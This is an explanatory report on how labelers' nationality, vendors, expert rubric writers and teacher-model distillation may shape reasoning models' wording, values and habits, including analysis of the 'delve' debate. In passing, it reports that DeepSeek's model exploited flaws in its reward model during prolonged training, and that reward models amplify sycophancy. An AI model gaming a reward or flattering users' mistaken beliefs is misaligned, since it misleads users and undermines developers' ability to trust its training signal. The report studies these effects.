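# How data labeling supply chains may shape the behavior of reasoning models

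## How people and models produce the data that trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers first pretrain it on very large collections of text, which produces a base model. Post-training, which includes all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. This stage requires example answers, ratings, test problems and grading rules. People called labelers or annotators make some of this material, and other language models make much of the rest. Labelers work in many countries, and developers pay them, often through vendors and subcontractors, to write, rate, correct or grade training material.

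If a developer trained the same base model twice, with the same prompts and written guidelines but with labelers living in different countries, the two models might think or judge differently. The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the make-up of the feedback group may significantly influence a model. Their argument draws on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, and involves no training run, so it gives a reason to look for an effect but little evidence of its size.

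In this report, an imprint is a lasting difference in a model's behavior that comes from who or what produced its training data, when the task and instructions are the same. So a model that answers in Spanish because the user wrote in Spanish does not show an imprint. There are four kinds of imprint.

- **Wording** covers vocabulary, spelling and turns of phrase.
- **Language of the reasoning trace** is the language, or mixture of languages, in which the model works, whatever language the question came in.
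- **Values** show in what the model approves of, refuses or ranks higher where people disagree.
- **Reasoning habits** include how often the model checks a step, when it abandons an approach and how long it goes on.

Evidence that labelers influence a model in one way is weak evidence that they influence it in another. For example, a labeler who only picks the better of two answers may shift a model's values without writing any of its training text.

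### What each stage takes from people and from other models

Pretraining involves no labelers. The web pages, books and academic papers used in it contain their writers' idioms and opinions, and the developer's choice of sources determines the mix. A model can therefore lean toward one country's usage before labelers contribute anything, so a fair test of their influence compares the finished model with its own base model.

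Text from other models can enter training almost as early. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training, a further round of text prediction between pretraining and post-training, on 1,150 billion tokens (word fragments). About 80% of that data was synthetic (written by models). For each hard question, the developers collected several reasoning traces from openly available models. A model that supplies training text is called a teacher, and training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

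Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. It gives the writers of the examples the most freedom, since the model is trained to reproduce their every word, hedge and ordering of points. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on about 13,000 prompts with answers that about 40 contractors wrote. A person can write a paragraph of advice in a few minutes, but reasoning traces may run to thousands of words, so developers have mostly used models to write them.

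*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such procedure, used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, then sampled several traces per question from it and kept the readable ones that reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. Training of DeepSeek-R1 began with a few thousand of these examples. An intermediate version of R1 then generated about 600,000 reasoning examples for a second round of SFT, and DeepSeek reused the full set of roughly 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The annotators' style could therefore have passed from the first few thousand traces to seven models. It is hard to say how much of it survived, partly because, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*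 (2025) points out, the exact composition of the starting set remains unknown.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is easier to inspect because the institute publishes all of its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) assembled about 2.3 million SFT examples for the reasoning version. QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, wrote the traces for most of the mathematics and much of the code, and DeepSeek-R1, also Chinese, wrote those for chat and safety prompts. The team then filtered for signs of these teacher models' origin, deleting examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Other developers commonly train on teacher-written reasoning too, and *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) lists the OpenThoughts project and Phi-4-reasoning among the examples.

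In preference training, labelers choose between answers instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A reward model learned from the rankings to predict which answer a labeler would prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. With either method, labelers cannot add a phrase that the model never produces, but they can make a phrase it already produces much more common.

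Here too, models have taken over work that people did. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that its own model DeepSeek-V3 had judged, four times per pair, with the order of the answers shuffled. The judgments covered only the final summary, whereas a second reward model, for safety, also evaluated the reasoning trace. Ettinger and colleagues used no judge for their reasoning model's preference data. They took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a very small one, assuming that the large model reasons better. Nobody's taste directly decides which answer is preferred, but every preferred answer comes from the same large model and has its style.

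Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) limits the human contribution to problems, answer keys and software tests. An automatic check compares the model's final answer with the key and rewards a match. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a fixed format but did not constrain the reasoning in between. Labelers have almost no room to express their own habits in a numerical answer. But the check does not assess the language or style of the reasoning, so habits from earlier stages can persist where they do not reduce accuracy, and new ones can appear. RLVR also tends to increase switching between languages. R1-Zero had no SFT stage, yet the frequency of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during its training. Reinforcement learning can evidently strengthen a reasoning habit without a labeler demonstrating it, so attributing such a habit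 to a workforce requires ruling out this explanation.

Many questions have no answer key. For these, developers can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, and have a model grade answers against it. The rubric's author chooses the criteria, and the grading model settles doubtful cases, which are far more common with a criterion like "has a suitable tone" than with one like "gives the correct date." In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a Qwen model scored open-ended chat answers from 0 to 1 for quality, without a reference answer. When the criterion is this general, most of the standard comes from the grader's own training, which also relied on labelers and teacher models.

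### The labelers' tastes and the developer's instructions

A rating reflects both the person who gives it and the guidelines that person follows. Ouyang and colleagues separated the two when they asked whom their model had been aligned to. Their answers included the labelers, who wrote the examples and chose between outputs, and the researchers themselves, who wrote the guidelines and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

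Labeling instructions can shape a model's behavior regardless of who carries them out. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed factors. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility, that is, admissions of uncertainty. If they were right, a new workforce in another country would have reproduced the fault under the same guidelines. DeepSeek gives a similar account of why R1 more often writes "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Annotators rewrote reasoning in the "I" style because DeepSeek preferred it, on the grounds that users find it engaging. The company attributes R1's vivid reasoning to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

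Labelers rely on their own tastes where the guidelines give no instruction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that annotators favor answers that a base model already rates as more probable, even between answers matched on correctness. Hardly any guidelines ask for conventional phrasing, but people seem to like it anyway. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating interface among the influences on human judgments. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained distress at work also shifts what raters reward, but they have no measurements from preference labelers. Such an effect would complicate any comparison between countries, because labelers in one place often share a vendor and a schedule as well as a culture.

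Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models' accuracy at predicting labelers' preferences fell only slightly, from 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on to 69.6% for the others. Because all the labelers came from one hired and screened pool, this test measures differences between individuals but can't show how much preferences differ between countries.

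A taste that the whole pool shares is harder to detect, and *BA-DPO* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose two answers differ only in one attribute, such as the use of bullet points. In the paper's model, the chance that a labeler picks the bulleted answer depends on the sum of the labeler's own bias toward bullets and the tilt toward bullets that the trained model acquires. Adding a constant to every labeler's bias and subtracting it from the model's tilt leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Researchers can therefore use the ratings to measure how labelers differ from each other, but they need a second group or some outside standard to measure how far the whole group leans.

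### How a slight preference can become a marked habit

Two formulas connect a labeler's choices to a model's behavior. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models. It gives each answer a score r, its reward, and sets

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Read backwards, the formula says that the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds with which labelers prefer a to b.

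The second formula describes where preference training ends up. Developers usually ask for high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a number β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on the exact solution of this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

The constant of proportionality is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. The odds between a and b then change by a factor of exp((r_a − r_b)/β). Substituting the first formula into the second turns this factor into the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β. Training therefore multiplies the model's odds by the labelers' odds when β = 1, and by the tenth power of those odds when β = 0.1.

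If two equally good answers differ only in a turn of phrase and labelers prefer one by 52 to 48, the reward gap is ln(52/48), or about 0.08. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, and training with β = 0.05 multiplies them by about 5. A model that was indifferent at the start now chooses the favored phrase 69% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second, and slightly stronger preferences have much larger effects.

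| Labelers' preference | Reward gap | Odds multiply by, at β = 0.1 | Odds multiply by, at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52:48 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 53:47 | 0.12 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | 58 | 3,300 |

A split of 52 to 48 can arise even if four labelers in five have no preference and the fifth prefers the phrase by 60 to 40. Collecting more ratings averages out random errors, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that it does not shrink the effect of a consistent tilt in part of the workforce. Similarity among labelers makes the tilt harder to measure. In one illustration from their paper, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters.

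The calculation behind the table assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model that fits them perfectly and training that reaches the optimum, so its numbers are not forecasts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) names the same idealizations as limits of its analysis. The factors in the table multiply odds, so a factor of 2.2 would raise a phrase that the model used once in a thousand answers to about twice in a thousand. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes.

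Current reasoning models depart further from the formula. DeepSeek set its drift penalty at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. It also rescaled rewards within each group of sampled answers, and it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because using it for longer led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty from their reinforcement learning stage and describe this as common practice. With a β of 0.001, the formula would multiply the odds in the worked example by a number with 35 digits. In such systems, the length of training and the size of each update limit the effect, and the formula includes neither.

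The evidence for the predicted direction is stronger. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model produce several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, the one they kept agreed with the error more often on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

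## Who labels the data, and where

Developers rarely publish where their labelers live. OpenAI did so for two early models. Most of what outsiders know about the labelers of later models comes from journalists, campaigners, policy writers and the vendors that sell the data.

### OpenAI's two surveys

The first survey covered people who labeled data for a model that summarized Reddit posts. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected almost 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries. They found their labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. Twenty-one of the labelers answered an optional, anonymous questionnaire. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a similar questionnaire.

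| Nationality | Summarization model, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | none | 22% |
| Indian | 5% | 5% |
| Others, 5% each | British, Serbian, South African, Turkish | Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean |
| Survey respondents | 21 | 19 |

Stiennon and colleagues describe their labelers as "more likely to be White and American". Those were the largest groups, but neither was a majority. People who called themselves White made up 42.9% of respondents.

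These percentages come from very few people. The InstructGPT column fits 18 answers to the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About 22 of the roughly 40 contractors gave no nationality, so the team could have included anywhere from 3 to 25 Americans. The apparent fall in the American share between the two projects is based on nine Americans in one survey and three in the other. Both tables also count people rather than the data they produced, and a labeler who stayed for the whole project may have produced many times as much as one who left early.

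Ouyang and colleagues describe their labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but in their own table Americans and Filipinos together make up only 39%. The ethnicity question may explain the mismatch. Its results include no South Asian category, and 52.6% of respondents chose "Southeast Asian", more than twice the Filipino share. Some Bangladeshi labelers probably chose it as the closest option.

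Filipino or Bangladeshi influence on InstructGPT is also less likely than the nationality shares suggest, because OpenAI selected labelers who tended to agree with its researchers. Candidates ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers' answers. Candidates also wrote sample answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers wanted an average score of about 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. At least 96% of the instructions in the data were in English. In its guidelines for the final evaluation, OpenAI also addressed national habits, telling labelers that "football" should not mean American football by default.

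On the earlier project, after training and the dismissal of the weakest performers, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). But that result covers choices between summaries, and has little bearing on the vocabulary of the example answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote. Contractors could pass every one of these checks and still write in their own national variety of English.

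### Low-wage labeling and the hidden client

As demand grew, developers bought more of this work from vendors, and vendors recruited where wages were low. The British campaign group Privacy International's explainer *Humans in the AI loop*, which relies mostly on press investigations, names Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela as places where the supply chain has spread. Annotators in the United States might earn $10 to $25 an hour for work that paid as little as $2 in Kenya. Pay also varied by language. Expert Finnish speakers could earn $23 an hour, and expert writers of Bulgarian $5.64.

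Workers have confirmed that some of this labor went into well-known models. In May 2024, 97 data labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden. They described labeling images and text to train tools such as ChatGPT, often for more than eight hours a day and for less than $2 an hour, with material that included killings and child abuse. Work like this can shape what a model refuses to produce, but people who mark a passage as violent cannot pass on their own phrasing. Other Kenyan workers labeled pedestrians in videos or clothing in photographs, which does not affect how a reasoning model writes. Unless the task is also known, the fact that data was labeled in a particular country is weak evidence that workers there shaped a model's behavior.

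The location of the workforce also changes quickly, because a vendor needs no local premises and can move to another country within days. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, which researchers have since used as a natural experiment on word choice. Kenyan labelers told investigators that Remotasks left without paying for hours they had already worked. One annotator there had noticed tasks becoming scarce as the work went to Nepal and the Philippines. Two versions of the same model, trained a year apart under the same guidelines, could therefore use labelers from different countries without any decision by the developer.

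The mix of countries where annotators work may vary even within a week. Former Scale AI employees said pay varied with how many annotators were available and how fast the client needed the data. One Kenyan worker regularly woke every few hours at night to check for tasks, because many appeared late and without warning. In such a system, the hour a vendor releases a batch partly determines which countries' workers complete it.

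Subcontracting hides the client from data labelers. They sign up with a platform whose name may differ from the vendor's, and the vendor does not tell them which developer buys the data. In 2023, The Verge found that Kenyan labelers on Remotasks did not know Scale AI owned it, and that neither company's website mentioned the other. Projects had code names such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". Surge AI, a competitor of Scale AI, recruits similarly. Privacy International treated Surge AI's link to the platforms DataAnnotation and Taskup as speculation, but the encyclopedia article *Surge AI* now lists Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid as subsidiaries, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers.

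This arrangement limits what worker surveys can establish. Fairwork, a research project that rates labor platforms, found that 250 data labelers spent over six hours on average on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking qualifying tests. Such surveys can document pay, hours and location, but they can't link respondents to a particular model, because respondents don't know which model they worked on. The vendor knows but has commercial reasons not to say, and platforms warn workers against revealing much about their projects.

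### The shift to credentialed experts

In 2025 and 2026, the best-documented growth in the market was in work for people with degrees and professional experience. This growth came from the grading problem described earlier. Models trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but remained unreliable, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who work for the San Francisco vendor Mercor. Developers therefore paid professionals to write rubrics for work that no automatic check can grade, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement.

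The report illustrates what the new labelers contribute through the experience of Katya, a pseudonym for a former journalist and content marketer. She saw a recruiter's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. After an interview with an AI system, she joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a long list of criteria that such an answer should meet. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

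An expert who supplies the problem, the reference answer and the grading standard has more influence than someone who only ranks answers. Her habits could enter training through all three, though reviewers may remove some of them. Mercor managers referred to the developer only as "the client", so better credentials and pay had not made the supply chain more transparent. Mercor canceled the project within days.

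Katya's next assignment was to grade real conversations between users and a chatbot, including whether the chatbot's tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English, so a grader in one country was deciding what tone was proper toward people in others. Some job advertisements are explicitly for people with cultural knowledge, including one for experts in the humor of North American early to mid-teens. But most of the advertised work is for people in particular professions.

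The expert vendors pay much higher hourly rates than the older platforms. *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that Surge AI's Data Annotation Tech paid around $30 an hour, and that both Surge and Scale face lawsuits in California over misclassified workers and unpaid wages. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale.

The size of the expert workforce is harder to establish, because the figures come from the vendors, who use them to attract customers and investors. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, a figure that TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats. But Mercor also says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred members work in a given week, so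 the larger figure is almost useless as a guide to who makes the data.

Financial documents allow a rough check on the smaller figure of 30,000 people. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a US news report relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks, the contractors' share is about $525 per person per week, or less than 12 hours of work at $45 an hour. The estimate combines figures from different dates and takes the $45 rate from a single advertisement, but it suggests a large pool of part-time workers, very different from OpenAI's closely supervised team of about 40.

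None of these figures is broken down by country. Mercor began by matching engineers abroad with technology companies, so its pool has probably been international from the start. The available details are about employers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes an evaluation suite for which Mercor assembled 256 professionals with nearly 13 years of experience on average. They included former McKinsey consultants, Morgan Stanley bankers and corporate lawyers from Disney, and each spent five to ten days building simulated companies in which AI agents could practice. If people like these influence a model's behavior, that influence might reflect the conventions of large American firms more than anyone's nationality. Someone in Mumbai or Manila who trained at the same consultancy as a colleague in New York could pass on much the same habits.

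The vendors' customers also determine much of the data's content. Developers test a model, find what it still cannot do and order new tasks to fill the gap. The same vendors serve several competing developers. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company's work for leading AI labs and for other businesses draws on "the same expert network". This is a sales pitch, but a shared workforce would matter for research because two models from different companies could resemble each other when the same people wrote rubrics for both, even if neither developer copied the other.

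Vendors also use models to generate data and judge other models' attempts. Dagher reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed spending more on model use than on employees, and TrustList puts the ratio at three to one. The comparison appears to cover Mercor's own staff and not its contractors, so it does not show that models produce most of the data. It does mean that a dataset sold as expert work may contain a good deal of machine text, in addition to any chatbot output that labelers paste in on their own initiative. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, alleges that some suppliers use experts' names to endorse synthetic data.

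### Trade between American and Chinese companies

People often assume that American models are trained on data from American vendors and Chinese models on data from Chinese ones, and there is some support for this. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) concludes that the two countries largely rely on separate annotation ecosystems. Regulation is one likely cause. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a policy paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Chinese companies can face government restrictions that require them to use data processed in mainland China.

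There is very little public evidence that Chinese vendors supply American labs. Hovde describes American dependence on vendors controlled by a foreign competitor as a risk that officials should watch for, but names no case of it. The nearest example in her paper is Sapien, a company founded in Canada and headquartered in San Francisco, which employs labelers around the world, particularly in China. Sapien's customers may also be Chinese, however, since Hovde notes that a number of American vendors run labeling operations in China specifically to serve the Chinese market. No public evidence so far links Chinese labelers to a particular American reasoning model. The documented Chinese contribution to American models is model-written text, such as the Qwen and DeepSeek traces in Olmo 3.

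There is better evidence that American and Australian data companies sell to Chinese labs, though some of it comes from interested parties. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, a technology reporter. Dagher, who wants Washington to ban such sales, cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. Neither the labs nor the vendors have published accounts that would confirm the estimate.

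Dagher also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Surge AI sells training environments (simulated software in which a model practices tasks) to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments account for a large part of the gains in two models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis qualified both claims with "we think" or "we believe", but Dagher's quotation leaves those words out.

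Two people with knowledge of the matter told The Information, for *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, that Mercor plans to open a new Asian office in 2027, which would help it win clients including Chinese model developers. The founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale AI, have attacked Mercor over sales to Chinese customers. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive denied that the company helps anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since the competitors would gain from restrictions on Mercor and Mercor gains from the sales, so we can't tell from their accounts how much data Mercor has sold to Chinese customers.

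China's own expert vendors are very new. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But by September, UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. According to 虎嗅网, the Chinese boom is half a year to a year behind the American one. It reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, before this boom, so the new vendors cannot have shaped its behavior.

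Model makers in China have also begun to run ablations on the data they buy, training with and without a dataset and comparing the results. Some have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disarray. These companies could just as easily look for an imprint by comparing the two models' wording and judgments as well as their scores. If any have done so, they haven't published the results.

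A model's country of origin is a poor guide to where its labelers are from. A Chinese model may have learned from problems that American bankers wrote, and an American model may have learned from rankings by Filipinos and Bangladeshis. A study that attributes differences between Chinese and American models to their labelers needs evidence about who produced the data, as well as where the developers are based.

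### What developers have to disclose

The most detailed request for this information, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has no legal force. A team led from Stanford University first published this scorecard in October 2023. Seven of its 100 indicators covered data labor: whether a developer used it, who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions and protections they had, and which outside companies took part. The ten developers in that first edition disclosed less about data labor than about almost any other subject.

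European Union law is binding but requires less disclosure. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template sorts data by origin into public datasets, data from third parties, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. A provider can complete it without disclosing its labelers' countries, languages or pay, but must identify which models produced its synthetic data. The public in Europe may therefore learn more about the models that generated training data than about the people who labeled it.

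A second European document, the Model Documentation Form, covers a little more. It is part of the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, and developers use it to describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources they used for annotation. But they give the completed form to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. Even a regulator might receive a vendor's name and a description of the process with no breakdown of the workforce.

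System cards, the reports that developers release alongside new models, have added little information about labelers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) gives somewhat more detail, stating that Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it is committed to using platforms that pay fairly. Neither card names a platform or a country, or gives the number of workers.

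For current reasoning models, press reports and vendors' statements identify many of the commercial relationships, such as Mercor's with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These sources do not connect a vendor's workers to a particular model, let alone a stage of its training. The first languages and countries of the people who produced example answers, preferences and rubrics remain undisclosed, as does the share of the data that each group contributed. The proportion of purchased "expert" data that a model wrote is also undisclosed, as are most of the guidelines given to labelers. Without those guidelines, it is hard to tell a labeler's taste from a client's instruction.

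## Word choice and varieties of English

The best-known claim that labelers influence a model's wording concerns the verb "delve". On 7 April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that a stranger's email had used the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew over 17 million views and angry replies from Nigerians, one of whom pointed out that they had learned such words in school and used them in formal writing long before AI. Nine days later the journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation in the Guardian. He wrote that Nigerians use "delve" much more often in business English than people in England or the United States do, and that because African workers had supplied example inputs and outputs for training, developers had ended up with a system that "writes slightly like an African".

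Two days after Hern's column appeared, Willison (2024) called its explanation "a pretty solid theory" in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, but his summary changed the mechanism. Hern had written about workers who supply example text, while Willison described workers who compare answers and vote for the best one.

Either mechanism requires that Nigerians use or like "delve" more than other English speakers do, and that they produced a good part of the training data. There is little public evidence that they produced that much of the data. OpenAI's incomplete survey of InstructGPT's labelers lists no Nigerians, although ChatGPT's labelers may have been different people. Researchers have had more success studying whether Nigerians favor "delve", because they can count how often people use it.

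### How common "delve" is in Nigerian English

In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026), a linguist at the University of Nigeria, looked up "delve into" in a large corpus of online news divided by country. The phrase was most frequent in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the countries where it was most common. If national usage explains ChatGPT's frequent use of the phrase, Indian or Malaysian labelers are at least as plausible a source as Nigerian ones.

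This does not quite refute Hern, who compared Nigeria with England and the United States, because Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well above those two countries. He was writing about business English, while the corpus contains news. The corpus also continues past the release of ChatGPT. "Delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023. Some of the difference between countries may therefore reflect how quickly their journalists adopted chatbots.

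Ugwuanyi also asks why critics singled out "delve". The word ranked ninth in one list drawn from 50,000 ChatGPT responses, behind "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry", and thirty-sixth in another ranking from 2024. A theory about Nigerian English should explain the other words too.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) of Florida State University searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause, such as a new virus. They then had GPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the words that had jumped, GPT-3.5 used 21 significantly more than the human authors had, including "delves", "intricate", "underscores", "showcasing" and "realm". In the biomedical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

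Juzek and Ward looked up these words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of samples from national varieties, and found no evidence that they were especially common in any variety. They concluded that their initial analysis did not support Hern's hypothesis. The result is some evidence because it covers many words, but it is weak for any single word. The corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, so a word that people use once or twice per million words may not appear at all.

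The one count that supports Hern has the same problem. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) reports that "delve" is about four times as frequent in written Nigerian English as in American English. The paper counts bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words, and its Nigerian figure comes from five bigrams containing "delve" out of roughly 400,000. A word in mid-sentence belongs to two bigrams ("to delve", "delve into"), so the five may come from as few as three uses of the word, and a single Nigerian author who uses it often could account for the whole difference.

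### What raters prefer

Labelers might reward these words even if their own national variety does not use them much. There is good evidence that something in post-training promotes them. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable the human abstracts and the GPT-3.5 versions were to Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. For the base model, they were about equally predictable, with scores of 1.616 for the human text and 1.633 for GPT-3.5's (lower means more predictable). For the chat version, which had been through post-training, the scores were 1.051 and 0.886. Post-training had evidently moved Llama toward the style of another company's chatbot. But the scores cover whole abstracts, so the 21 words may have contributed only a little to the change.

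In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, the follow-up study of individual words, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruct (post-trained) versions of Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more than the human authors had in the real second halves. These words include 28 of the 32 that previous researchers had named as typical of chatbots.

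This places the habit in post-training, at least for Llama, but post-training includes both example answers and ratings. To test whether ratings could be responsible, Juzek and Ward had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored every version by how many of the promoted words it contained, then paired high-scoring versions with low-scoring ones of similar length, ending up with 30 pairs. They recruited 400 people through the research platform Prolific, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that developers are thought to use. Participants saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they preferred.

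The study excluded nearly half of its recruits for failing attention checks, rating too fast or finishing too few items, which left 213 people and 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version richer in promoted words 52.4% of the time. Under the idealized formula given earlier, a preference of this size could more than double a model's odds of choosing such a version.

The main limit on what the experiment shows about Nigerian labelers is that no American or British group rated the same pairs. Such a group might also have chosen the wordier versions 52.4% of the time, or more often. Without that comparison, the result shows that some people slightly prefer these words, but gives no reason to connect the preference with where they live. Juzek and Ward leave that connection open. Age is one possible explanation, since their recruits were 30 years old on average and most of the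 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The task is another, since people who skim unfamiliar scientific text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up.

The experiment also could not test "delve". Because the word had become notorious, the researchers discarded every version that contained it or any of the other 20 words from their first study.

The preference is also less certain than it looks. The main significance test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although the same 213 people judged the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs. It also gives 52.4%, but its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The paper describes the second analysis as highly significant, but the test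 compares the preference with zero instead of 50%.

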